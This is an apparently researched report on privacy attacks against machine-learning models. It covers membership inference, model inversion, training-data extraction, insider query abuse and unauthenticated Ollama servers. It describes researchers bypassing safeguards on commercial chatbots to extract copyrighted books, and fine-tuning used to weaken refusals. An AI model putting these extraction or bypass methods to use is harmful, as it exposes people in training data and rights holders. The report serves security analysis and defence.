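A membership test has two kinds of success and failure to measure. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags by mistake. Many earlier studies had reported a single accuracy figure, which hides the difference. Carlini and colleagues compared the attacks on two sets of small pictures, sorted into 10 and 100 categories:

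| Attack | Accuracy, 10 categories | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Accuracy, 100 categories | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off on the loss | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| Likelihood ratio | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

The attacks have similar accuracy. But if the attacker can tolerate wrongly flagging only one in a thousand examples that were not in the training data, the first attack is useless, while the last finds between a twelfth and a quarter of the examples that were.

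The researchers also compared two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and makes a 50/50 guess for everyone else, while the other has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person. Both have the same accuracy, but the first completely exposes some people and the second is practically useless.

False positives matter so much because most people are usually not in the data. Suppose that the bank has 100,000 customers and that 1,000 of them are in the training data because the bank once investigated them. An attacker with everyone's payment history runs a test that catches 10% of members:

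| False-positive rate | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 1% | 100 | 990 | 9% |

At the 1% rate, more than nine in ten of the people flagged were never under investigation, so a blackmailer using the list would mostly contact the wrong people. Even at the 0.1% rate, half of those flagged were never under investigation.

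The same test is much more useful to someone who already suspects a particular person. A flag multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two rates:

$$\text{odds after a flag} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{true-positive rate}}{\text{false-positive rate}}$$

With a true-positive rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 1%, a flag multiplies the odds that the bank investigated someone by ten. For a customer picked at random, the odds rise from 1:99 to about 1:10, which is the 9% in the table. If someone already thought there was an even chance that the bank had investigated their business partner, a flag would raise the probability from 50% to about 91%. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would rise to 99%.

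A negative result is weak evidence that the partner is not a member. The test misses 90% of members and correctly clears at least 99% of non-members, so if it doesn't flag the partner, the probability that they are a member falls only from 50% to about 48%.

Carlini and colleagues preferred the two rates to the share of flags that are right because the rates don't depend on how many members there are. Anyone who knows the rates can work out that share for their own situation. But to judge how dangerous an attack is from a published success rate, readers also need some idea of what the attacker knew beforehand.

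### Guessing a missing attribute

In model inversion, the attacker knows part of a person's record and uses the model to guess the rest. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) studies a model that predicts the right dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The dose depends partly on a patient's genes and can differ tenfold between patients. The researchers trained a linear model on data from 2,644 patients and kept data from 853 others for comparison. They assumed an attacker who knows a patient's age, race, height, weight and stable dose, and wants to learn which variant of a gene the patient has.

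The attacker tries each variant in turn, gets the model's predicted dose, and checks how well it fits the dose that the patient really takes. If the patient's other attributes $x_i$ are partly unknown, the attacker adds up all the possibilities that match what they know. The guess is the variant $t$ with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(t) = \sum_{x:\ x_t = t} \pi(y, f(x)) \prod_i p(x_i)$$

Here $p(x_i)$ is how common each attribute is in the population, and $\pi(y, f(x))$ is how likely a patient with predicted dose $f(x)$ is to need the real dose $y$. The following example uses made-up numbers for a patient who takes 38 mg a week, with everything but the gene known and a typical prediction error of 10 mg:

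| Variant | Share of population | Predicted dose | Fit with 38 mg | Share × fit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A/A | 30% | 20 mg | 0.20 | 0.06 | 9% |
| A/G | 36% | 30 mg | 0.73 | 0.26 | 40% |
| G/G | 34% | 40 mg | 0.98 | 0.33 | 51% |

Without the model, the attacker would guess A/G and have a 36% chance of being right. With it, they would guess G/G and have a 51% chance.

In the real study, the attack predicted the variant of one gene, VKORC1, with up to 58% accuracy, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common variant. A model trained specifically to predict this variant was only about 5 percentage points more accurate than the attack. For a second gene, CYP2C9, the attack was no more accurate than always guessing the most common variant, which was right 75% of the time.

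It is less clear that the attack reveals the training data. If a gene affects the dose, it does so in everyone, and a good model will reflect this whoever took part in the study. Shokri and colleagues pointed out that such inferences also work on people who were never in the data, so the developer of a useful model can't prevent them by choosing different participants. The warfarin results largely support this. The attack on VKORC1 was about 3 percentage points more accurate for patients in the training data than for other patients, so most of its 22-point gain would have applied to any patient.

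Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, tested whether these attacks reveal more than imputation does. Imputation is a standard statistical method that fills in a missing value from the values around it, and it requires only some data about similar people. On census and hospital records, the best existing attack through an API was about as accurate as imputation without any access to the model. Three other attacks did no better than imputation overall, and in three of four tests, always guessing the most common value would have worked at least as well.

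They then measured how the answer changes with what the attacker already has. The task was to pick out Hispanic patients from Texas hospital data, and the table gives the share of the attacker's 100 most confident guesses that were right:

| Records the attacker already has | No access to the model | Query access | Access to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
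| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

An attacker with 5,000 similar records gained nothing from the API, and the differences in that row are within the margin of error. An attacker with only 50 gained 9 percentage points from the API and 26 from the weights. The objection is therefore mostly right about query access, but it depends on the attacker already knowing the population well. An attacker who doesn't can learn about the population from the model. Jayaraman and Evans count this as a privacy risk too, even though a person can't avoid it by keeping their own record out of the data.

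Some models do tie an output to one person. A face-recognition model may have a separate label for each employee, so a typical input for that label is a picture of that employee's face. In a follow-up to the warfarin study, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart developed attacks that use the confidence values an API returns, including one on face recognition (*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*). Shokri and colleagues noted that such attacks produce a set of features for the label, not an actual training picture. For a face, those features may be enough to identify the person.

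### Text that a language model has memorised

A language model can also reveal training data directly, by reproducing it in its output. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, in which a model's weights store a passage in some form, from extraction, in which an attacker gets the model to reproduce that passage.

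Researchers have studied extracting training data from large language models since at least 2021, when Nicholas Carlini and his co-authors published the first study. In 2023, Milad Nasr and co-authors got training text out of ChatGPT without access to its weights or training data. They counted a passage only if at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words, exactly matched a large collection of text that OpenAI had probably used. The longest passage was slightly over 4,000 characters, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). The prompts in the 2023 study were unrelated to the text that came back, so an attacker can sometimes find passages they didn't know about, whereas membership inference only works on a record they already have.

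The standard measurement is more controlled. Researchers take 100 tokens of known training text, give the model the first 50, and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. The length matters because a good model can guess the end of a common phrase without having memorised anything. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens in OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated before the end of its training data and 5,000 from entries dated afterwards:

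| Length of the text to complete | Training passages reproduced | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The last column gives the share of later passages that the same test would flag, even though the model can't have memorised them. About a quarter of the apparent successes at 10 tokens were therefore no better than guesswork. At 50 tokens almost none were, and the one later passage the model reproduced turned out to repeat older text.

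The researchers turned this comparison into a test with a chosen false-positive rate. They score $N$ passages that the model can't have memorised by how probable it makes them, score the suspected passage $s$ in the same way, and calculate

$$\hat p(s) = \frac{1 + \text{number of comparison passages that score at least as high as } s}{N + 1}$$

If $\hat p(s)$ is at most 1%, they conclude that the model memorised the passage. This rule wrongly flags at most 1% of comparable new passages. With 5,000 comparison passages, the lowest false-positive rate they can guarantee is 1 in 5,001, or 0.02%. The test also handles prompts that contain a passage and ask for it back. A chatbot repeats old and new text equally well, so the passage doesn't stand out from the comparison passages.

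A model may have memorised a passage and still be extremely unlikely to write it. If the probability of producing the passage in one attempt is $p$, the probability of producing it at least once in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$, so reaching a 95% chance takes about $3/p$ attempts. For a passage with $p = 1/1{,}000$, that is about 3,000 attempts. For one with $p = 10^{-21}$, it would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second.

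A model can memorise much more of a text than an outsider can extract. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues scored every passage of *The Da Vinci Code* with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, and used a later book by the same author for comparison. They concluded that the model had memorised 68.5% of the book. But with 100,000 attempts per passage, someone could extract only 12.3% of it word for word, or 18.7% if small differences are allowed. These measurements also require the probability of every token, which many APIs don't return, so an outsider may be unable to tell what a model has memorised beyond the passages it writes.

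### Books from production models

Books make good test cases because anyone can compare the output with the original. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models on 200 books and found that most models had not memorised most books, in whole or in part. One exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The researchers could extract almost the whole text by starting from the book's first few words.

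That experiment needed control over how the model picks its next token, which commercial APIs don't offer. They also have safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried 13 books on four commercial models through their ordinary APIs. They supplied only the opening of a book, usually a sentence or two, and then repeatedly asked for more. Only nearly exact passages with at least 100 matching words counted, a stricter requirement than the usual 50 tokens. The best runs on the first Harry Potter book went as follows:

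| Model | Safeguards bypassed first | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter. When the researchers restarted it at later chapters and retried after refusals, they sometimes got more text, so a model that refuses to continue may still have memorised the rest. The settings differed between models, so the table can't be used to rank the four companies.

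As a check, the researchers also tried the method on a novel published in July 2025, after the training data of all four models ended, and it failed. This makes it very unlikely that the models were reconstructing books from general knowledge of novels. The researchers told the companies in September 2025, and 90 days later the method still worked on some of the systems.

The Harry Potter results are far from typical. Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, and extraction of one of the 13 books, *The Duchess War*, failed at the first step with every model. Famous books are probably easy to extract because copies and quotations of them are common on the web and may appear in the training data many times. A letter or a medical note that appears once is much harder to extract, and an attacker would have no original to check the output against.

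Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model through an API. Customers still can't see the weights, but they can change how the model behaves, including its tendency to refuse. Cooper describes a 2024 experiment in which Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles. The text came from OpenAI's earlier training, not from the data they had supplied.

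It is disputed how much of a book this can bring out. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on some books and tested them on 81 others. The researchers gave each model detailed plot summaries and sampled 100 replies for each excerpt. They reported recovering as much as 85% to 90% of a book. Cooper argues that this figure is invalid, for reasons to do with how it was counted:

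- Any run of five words that matched the book counted as recovered, wherever in the book it occurred.
- The matches came from about 100 times as much text as the book contains.
- The summaries were based on the excerpts themselves and could give away their wording. The researchers removed five-word overlaps with the prompt, but that doesn't catch shorter ones.
- There was no comparison with books that the models couldn't have memorised.

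Cooper co-wrote several of the other studies of memorised books and so is not a disinterested critic, but the criticism of short matches looks right. Five words are about seven tokens, and a quarter of the matches in the Wikipedia experiment were worthless even at ten tokens. Cooper accepts that the same study recovered unbroken passages of hundreds of words, and those are good evidence of memorisation. Without the missing comparison, nobody can tell how far below 85% the true share is.

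### Membership tests on large language models

The likelihood-ratio test did well on image models, but telling whether a document was in a large language model's training data is much harder. The model usually trains on a huge collection of text only once, so each document has little effect on its weights. Training hundreds of shadow models of the same size is also far too expensive for most attackers, so they have to use tests without shadow models, which often do little better than chance in controlled experiments.

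Some studies had reported good results for these cheaper tests, but their comparison was flawed. They used documents from before a model's cut-off date as members and newer documents as non-members. Old and new documents differ in topic and wording, so a test can score well by separating old texts from new ones, even if it cannot detect membership.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the test that needs much more computation, to find out whether the tests or the models were responsible for the poor results. They trained over 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, and used 128 shadow models for most attacks. Their main measure was AUC, the probability that the test scores a random member higher than a random non-member. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1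 for a perfect test.

For models trained in the usual way, with one pass over an amount of text suited to their size, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699, which is clearly better than guessing (0.5) but still weak. Larger models were not consistently easier to attack. The highest AUC was for a model with 85 million weights, while the model with a billion weights scored 0.553. But when the researchers kept the amount of training text fixed, larger models leaked more.

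The attacker did better when a model trained on the same text repeatedly. When a small model trained twice on half of the text instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. For another model, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. A company that fine-tunes a model with several passes over a small set of its own files may therefore expose those files more than the original model's developer exposed its web text. Longer documents and those used late in training also tended to be easier to identify.

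The AUC has the same weakness as accuracy, because it averages over false-positive rates that no attacker would accept. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attack that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty, and no others, would have an AUC of about 0.51. A low AUC for a language model therefore doesn't prove that every document is safe. The AUC can also rise without noticeably improving the test at the lowest false-positive rates, as happened after the second pass over the text.

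The most confident results weren't very reliable either. Of the 1,000 documents that the test rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were members, in a pool where half of all documents were. A member was therefore about 2.5 times as likely as a non-member to be in the top 1,000. If only one document in 100 were a member, as with the bank's customers, about 2% of the documents rated this highly would be members. Many individual results also changed with the random order of the training data, so two equally good attacks on equally good models could give different answers for the same document.

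Hayes and colleagues then tried to extract the 713 documents they had correctly identified. Even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An attacker may therefore be able to tell that a document was in the training data without being able to recover its text. If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage unprompted, however, that is better evidence that the passage was in its training data than any of these tests can provide, because a model can only memorise text it was trained on.

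## Insiders who may query the model but not see the data

To test whether a model was trained on a particular person's data, someone needs query access, a record to test and a reason to care about the result. An organisation's own staff and partners often already have all three.

### How a model can undo a separation of duties

Organisations often split a sensitive process between people so that nobody can abuse it alone, a practice called separation of duties. At the hypothetical bank, investigators look into suspected fraud and clerks handle customers' everyday payments. The database blocks clerks from opening investigation files, but they can enter a customer's payment into the fraud model, which the bank trained on those files.

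A bank can create this problem while following sensible rules. The ICO's *Information security and integrity* tells organisations to grant access to an AI system only where there is a legitimate need and, separately, to limit access to personal information to authorised staff. The bank complies with both because the clerk needs the model for work and has no access to the files. The guidance also lists membership inference and model inversion as risks, but whoever assigns permissions would have to recognise that these risks apply to the clerk's account.

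Inside AI companies, the restricted material is often source code. A coding assistant that trained on a company's whole codebase, or can search it, may suggest code to an engineer even if the company restricts that code to another team. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports growing concern about this among security staff at leading AI companies. One of its examples is a 2025 demonstration in which researchers got GitHub's coding assistant to leak code from other people's private projects. The demonstration shows that an assistant can pass on what it can read, but not that any employee has exploited this.

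A company can make an assistant that searches its code check the engineer's permissions before fetching any of it. This doesn't work for code the model was trained on, because the weights don't contain separate files with lists of readers. The company has to keep the restricted code out of the training data or limit who can query the model. The bank's model has both problems, because it was trained on the investigation files and the system may also look up current facts about a customer for each query, such as the distance from their last purchase.

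### What each kind of insider adds

Compared with a member of the public who uses the same model, insiders tend to have the following advantages:

| Insider | Usual access | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Work account and internal tools | Knowledge of the customers and of the model's inputs, and a routine reason to query |
| Contractor | Temporary account on the client's systems | Sometimes test versions of a model, and knowledge of how the client names and stores things |
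| Partner organisation | API key under an agreement | Its own records of some of the same people, and a large volume of ordinary queries |
| Supplier's staff | Systems that host, test or help to train the model | Unreleased versions and technical details |
| Service account (an account that a program uses) | Stored credentials | A high query limit or none, and steady traffic that could hide extra queries |

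A service account gives a program access to the model, and anyone who maintains the program can use that access. The risk depends on how quickly they can collect the model's output. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report on how AI companies can prevent theft of their models, gives 100 tokens per second as an example of a limit on one set of credentials. At that rate, collecting 4 billion tokens, the amount of training data priced earlier for making a copy, would take 463 days. An internal program that summarises documents for a large company might need 10,000 tokens per second for its ordinary work. Someone who controlled that program could collect the same amount in under five days.

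Researchers at an AI company may also get more detailed outputs. For ordinary use, RAND suggests an interface that accepts only text and returns only tokens or their scores. For trusted researchers, it suggests one that accepts lists of numbers in place of text and returns the outputs of the model's final layer. This would let a researcher change an input by a tiny amount and measure the effect, which Carlini and colleagues said outsiders can't do with a language model. The model's size would still make its weights hard to recover. RAND also wants the security team to check that the interface is hard to abuse.

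Querying several versions of a model makes it easier to infer its training data. Suppose the bank retrains its model every month and an analyst can query both the old version and the new one. If the new version is much more confident about one customer's payment, the bank may have added that customer's file when it retrained. The old version can partly replace the shadow models described earlier, which the analyst would have to train. The evidence is weak, because retraining also changes the scores of customers whose files the bank didn't add.

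### A clerk at the bank

Suppose the bank uses the large neural network from the previous section, and a clerk wants to know whether the bank has ever investigated a neighbour who has an account there.

The clerk first tries the investigation database but can't open any files. If the system is badly designed, it may show "access denied" for customers who have a file and "no record found" for everyone else. The clerk can then tell who has a file without using the model.

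Otherwise, the clerk opens the neighbour's ordinary account and finds the amount, merchant, time and place of each of last year's payments. This is the step the bank is most likely to notice, since it may log who opens which account and the clerk has no business reason to open this one.

The clerk then enters one of the old payments into the model, which gives it a 4% probability of fraud. Without shadow models, the clerk can make only a rough comparison by entering similar payments by other customers. If those score around 15%, the model is unusually confident about the neighbour's payment, perhaps because it was trained on that payment or because the neighbour is a very predictable shopper.

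The clerk may also have had grounds for suspicion before querying the model. Perhaps the bank froze the neighbour's card for three days last March, and the clerk puts the chance of an investigation at one in five. A flag that multiplies the odds by ten, as in the previous section, would raise that to 71%. But the clerk's comparison is much cruder than a test with hundreds of shadow models. If a flag only doubled the odds, the estimate would rise to 33%, and most of the suspicion would still come from the frozen card.

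The ICO warns that someone who already has some personal information about people in the training data may be able to infer more about them, beyond what is true of similar people in general. Jayaraman and Evans's results suggest that a clerk who has seen thousands of accounts would learn little from the model about missing attributes such as income. The clerk could learn more by inferring whether a customer was in the training data, because experience with similar customers can show who looks suspicious but not whom the bank actually investigated.

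### The partner retailer

The retailer's checkout program sends each order to the bank under a single API key and gets back a probability. At 5,000 orders a day, normal business alone gives the retailer more than enough answers to solve for the 21 numbers of the bank's original logistic regression, if it knew all the inputs. But it doesn't know the ones the bank adds. The retailer could still train a look-alike on the inputs it does know, which would be least accurate for customers whose scores depend mainly on the bank's additions.

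Those additions can also reveal something about individual customers. Suppose two customers order the same television at about the same time for delivery to the same street, and the bank returns 2% for one and 40% for the other. The retailer sent nearly identical details, so most of the difference probably comes from what the bank looked up. The retailer can infer that the bank sees something unusual in the second customer's other payments, which the retailer has no right to read. This would happen even if the bank had trained the model on different people, so it isn't training-data inference.

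In a membership test, the retailer has less to work with than the clerk because it knows only the payments customers made in its own shop, but it has the advantage of knowing which of them the bank later reversed as fraudulent. The bank probably investigated many of those, so the retailer has some likely members of the training data, which few attackers outside the bank would have. It can see how the model scores them, and could then look for the same pattern among customers whose payments were never reversed.

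The bank may not know who at the retailer is querying the model. The checkout program, a fraud analyst and a contractor who maintains the checkout could all use the same key, and their queries would look like orders. The ICO recommends closely monitoring third parties' access to a model, but the bank would need the retailer's records to tell a real order from an invented one.

### How RAND ranks attackers

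RAND sorts attackers into five categories of "operational capacity", according to the resources behind an operation. The figures are rough upper limits for a single operation:

| Category | People and time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
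| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; also insiders | $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year, with a state's help | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, with a state's help | $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

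Insiders don't fit the scale well. RAND puts them in OC3 because a robust defence against them takes about as much investment as one against a crime syndicate, but it acknowledges that the necessary measures only partly overlap. The category is therefore a poor guide to what a particular insider can do. The bank clerk has no budget or hacking skills but knows whose card the bank froze last March, which ten professional hackers wouldn't know.

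Each category has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, whose measures should stop most attackers of that kind. SL2's measures don't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 adds an insider-threat programme, with background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. It also allows no more than 100 people to run their own code on the weights, with a cap on how much data comes out, and only 20 to copy them.

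RAND pays much less attention to queries because its subject is the theft of weights, and it excludes the confidentiality of training data and the misuse of legitimate APIs. It does count copying a model through its answers as theft, but the experts it interviewed disagreed about whether anyone could recover weights that way, with views ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". SL3 includes blocking queries that look like distillation or model inversion, for instance because there are unusually many, but a clerk who asks about five payments wouldn't stand out.

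In an October 2023 statement quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI said it was investing in safeguards against insiders to protect unreleased weights. It also said it gave third parties access through an API to keep weights, source code and other sensitive information under control. The quoted statement doesn't address what the API's answers might reveal about the training data.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's ranking to the know-how behind AI models, such as training techniques. The experts they consulted worried most about people, including employees who take bribes and those who say too much at conferences. They also added former employees to the list of threats, because they remember their work after the company closes their accounts.

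### What insiders are known to have done

In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. It was the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential files from Google's network to his personal cloud account. He downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

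The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. Ding had told potential investors that he could build such a machine by copying and modifying Google's technology. Querying a Google model would not have helped him do this unless Google had trained the model on those files.

Trade-secret suits between AI companies have also been about staff and confidential material, not queries. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of poaching employees and encouraging them to steal secrets. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February but allowed xAI to amend it. She found that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI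 itself.

She dismissed the amended suit for good in June. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to reveal secrets about its chatbot Grok, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. In comments republished by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, the litigator Sarah Tishler explained that xAI had to show that OpenAI received and used the secrets, and that downloaded files would not be enough on their own. The rulings were about OpenAI's liability, so they don't settle whether any employee took anything.

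One recent case did involve queries. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. The group included Apple and Goldman Sachs, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026), and Anthropic did not intend the model for public use. Within days, other people were using it too. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that they used information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup, to guess where the model was. Tom's Hardware adds that this worker gave colleagues access to the model.

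Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to EM360Tech. Much of the rest comes from the group that gained access and is less certain. The users reportedly asked for simple things such as websites, and nobody has accused them of copying the model or looking for its training data. In IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), the security specialist Jeff Brown attributed the breach to a contractor, shared credentials and predictable web addresses. The case still shows that a supplier's access can let people query an unreleased model without permission, and they would need that access before they could copy it.

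### Rare, or rarely noticed

None of these cases involves an insider who used a model's answers to learn about people in its training data. One explanation is that insiders seldom bother because they have easier or more informative options. Ding got complete documents, whereas a membership test would have given him only a probability. A curious clerk can ask a colleague in the investigations team or glance at a screen. Employees at AI companies may have even less reason to use the API, because some can access the weights directly. According to *Security*, an undated talk on protecting data centres, AI developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops.

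The other explanation is that nobody notices. Investigators could find Ding's files in his account and on his computer. But a clerk's query looks like any other in the log, no file goes missing, and the neighbour never finds out. Colleagues are also less likely to notice anything odd, because the clerk queries the fraud model all day for work. By contrast, RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

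The Mythos case suggests that even a company with strong reasons to watch a model can miss unauthorised queries for a while. According to Bloomberg's report, the group had been using the model since its release and still had access. RAND warns that publicly known attacks are only some of those that take place, although its warning is mainly about state hackers, who try much harder than a clerk to stay hidden.

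How much the lack of known cases tells us depends on the chance $d$ that any one incident comes to light. If there have been $n$ independent incidents, the probability that all of them have stayed secret is

$$P(\text{no known case}) = (1-d)^n$$

If half of all incidents came to light, there would be only a 3% chance that five would all stay secret, so the lack of known cases would be good evidence that they are rare. If only 1% came to light, there would be a 37% chance of hearing nothing after a hundred incidents. The true share is unknown, but it is probably much nearer 1% than 50% for a clerk who makes a handful of queries.

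Both explanations are probably right, but for different organisations. Where staff can easily open the files, few are likely to query a model instead, because that takes more work and gives a worse answer. Insiders have more reason to use the model where an organisation guards its records well but lets many employees query a model trained on them, as a hospital or the bank might. Those employees would also be the hardest to catch, because they query the model as part of their job.

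## Outsiders who reach an internal API through network weaknesses

An outsider who gets into an organisation's network can sometimes send the same queries as its staff. Suppose the bank's fraud model is still for internal use only. The intruder first needs a weakness, such as a web server with an old security flaw or a password that a contractor reused elsewhere. This gives them control of one account or machine inside the network, which may have nothing to do with fraud. They then have to reach the model's endpoint, the network address where it accepts queries. Programs that call the model have to store that address, and often an API key, so whoever controls such a program can read both. The intruder can then query the model with payment data, and the bank's log will show the queries as coming from that program, which already sends thousands every day.

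An intruder who gets no further than the API can copy the model more easily than they can learn about one person. They have an insider's access but don't know what an insider knows about customers, such as whose card the bank froze last March. They also can't run a membership test on a customer without that customer's payment records. Copying the model requires no knowledge of customers, and the program's code shows how to fill in the inputs.

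Many outsiders can skip some of these steps. They don't need a foothold in the network if the owner has put the server on the open internet, or if someone has published a key to an API that accepts calls from anywhere.

### Model servers without a password

Ollama is a free program for running language models on one's own computer. By default, it accepts queries only from that computer and doesn't ask for a password. Changing one setting lets the owner use it from a second machine, but also lets anyone on the internet use it if no firewall blocks them. According to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), users have asked for a built-in password since 2023, but the maintainers have rejected working code for one and recommend putting a separate program in front of Ollama.

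*Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelOne and the internet-scanning company Censys, has the largest count of these servers, with 175,108 Ollama hosts found in 130 countries over 293 days. Most were not online for long. Thirty-six percent appeared only once, and about 23,000 hosts produced most of the sightings. The total may include some machines several times because home internet connections can change address.

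Counts of servers open at one time are much lower. LeakIX found 12,269 Ollama servers without a password in February 2026. The security company Rapid7 found 7,675 on November 10, 2026 (Cornelißen, *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, 2026). The two companies may have searched differently, so the difference isn't good evidence that the number is falling.

Counts that include other software are even higher. Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had a login check at the web level (Paganini, 2026, *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*). Censys counted 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July 2026, up 63% in nine months (Hinton, 2026, *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers*). But most of the servers Censys counted run tools used alongside a model, and Censys notes that exposure alone doesn't prove a server is vulnerable. The Ollama counts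 are a better guide to how many models a stranger can query.

Most of those models are not worth extracting. The most common families in SentinelOne's study were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, which anyone can download for free. A stranger who finds one can use computing power at the owner's expense but learns nothing secret about the model.

A fine-tuned model is different, because its weights also reflect the owner's data. LeakIX found some that it describes as proprietary and the product of months of training, but it doesn't say how many. In some cases an outsider can copy such a model's weights directly from the open server instead of having to imitate the model. The copy may reveal something about the company's training files, particularly if the company trained on them several times. The outsider can also download the original model and compare its answers with those of the fine-tuned one.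 At the bank, only an analyst with access to two monthly versions could make a similar comparison.

Some servers may also give strangers access to private documents. SentinelOne found that 48% of hosts listed the ability to call tools, which lets a model operate other software, though this doesn't show that the owners had connected any. It also found that some hosts combined a chat model with an embedding model, as systems for searching documents do. Rapid7 found embedding models on 28% of the servers in its scan. SentinelOne warns that a stranger could ask such a system for a summary of internal plans, but this depends on how the owner built it. In many systems, a separate program searches the documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt, so a stranger who queries the model alone gets none of them.

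### Who visits an open server

Strangers do find these servers. Rapid7 looked only at the lists of installed models, and on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers (55%) it saw signs that someone other than the owner had been there:

| Sign in the list of models | Servers |
|---|---|
| A label that a visitor seems to have left as a marker | 3,091 |
| A model that the server fetched from a bare numerical address | 1,817 |
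| A model from a free tunnel or throwaway storage service | 1,721 |
| The names of GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus together, probably on small models | 1,190 |
| Coded references to files that may hold passwords or other secrets | 55 |

A server can appear in several rows. When a server fetches a model from a stranger's address, the stranger learns that it accepts outside commands and can connect to other machines. Much of this activity therefore looks like people testing which servers they could use later. Rapid7 could not tell whether anyone had obtained the files in the last row. On ten of the 55 servers in that row, the files referenced included Ollama's own private key.

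An open server can also give access to larger models elsewhere. Cornelißen reports that 79% of the servers listed at least one model that runs on Ollama's cloud service. If a server's owner has signed in to Ollama, strangers could use that model through the owner's account. Rapid7 sent no queries to the models, so it could not tell how many owners had signed in.

The fraud-detection company Vectoral set up 14 decoy servers in late October 2026 to see what visitors would ask for. Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, reports that the first malicious request arrived within five hours. Over four weeks, the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. About three-quarters of the requests only sought information about the server, such as its models or software version. About 6% of the addresses, or roughly 680, asked a model to write something.

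Copying a model or testing for membership requires answers from it, so at least 94% of the addresses were used for neither. Some probably belonged to researchers compiling counts like the ones above. But the decoys imitated ordinary, carelessly set up servers, so they can't show what visitors would do if they found a private model they recognised as valuable.

### Flaws in the software that runs models

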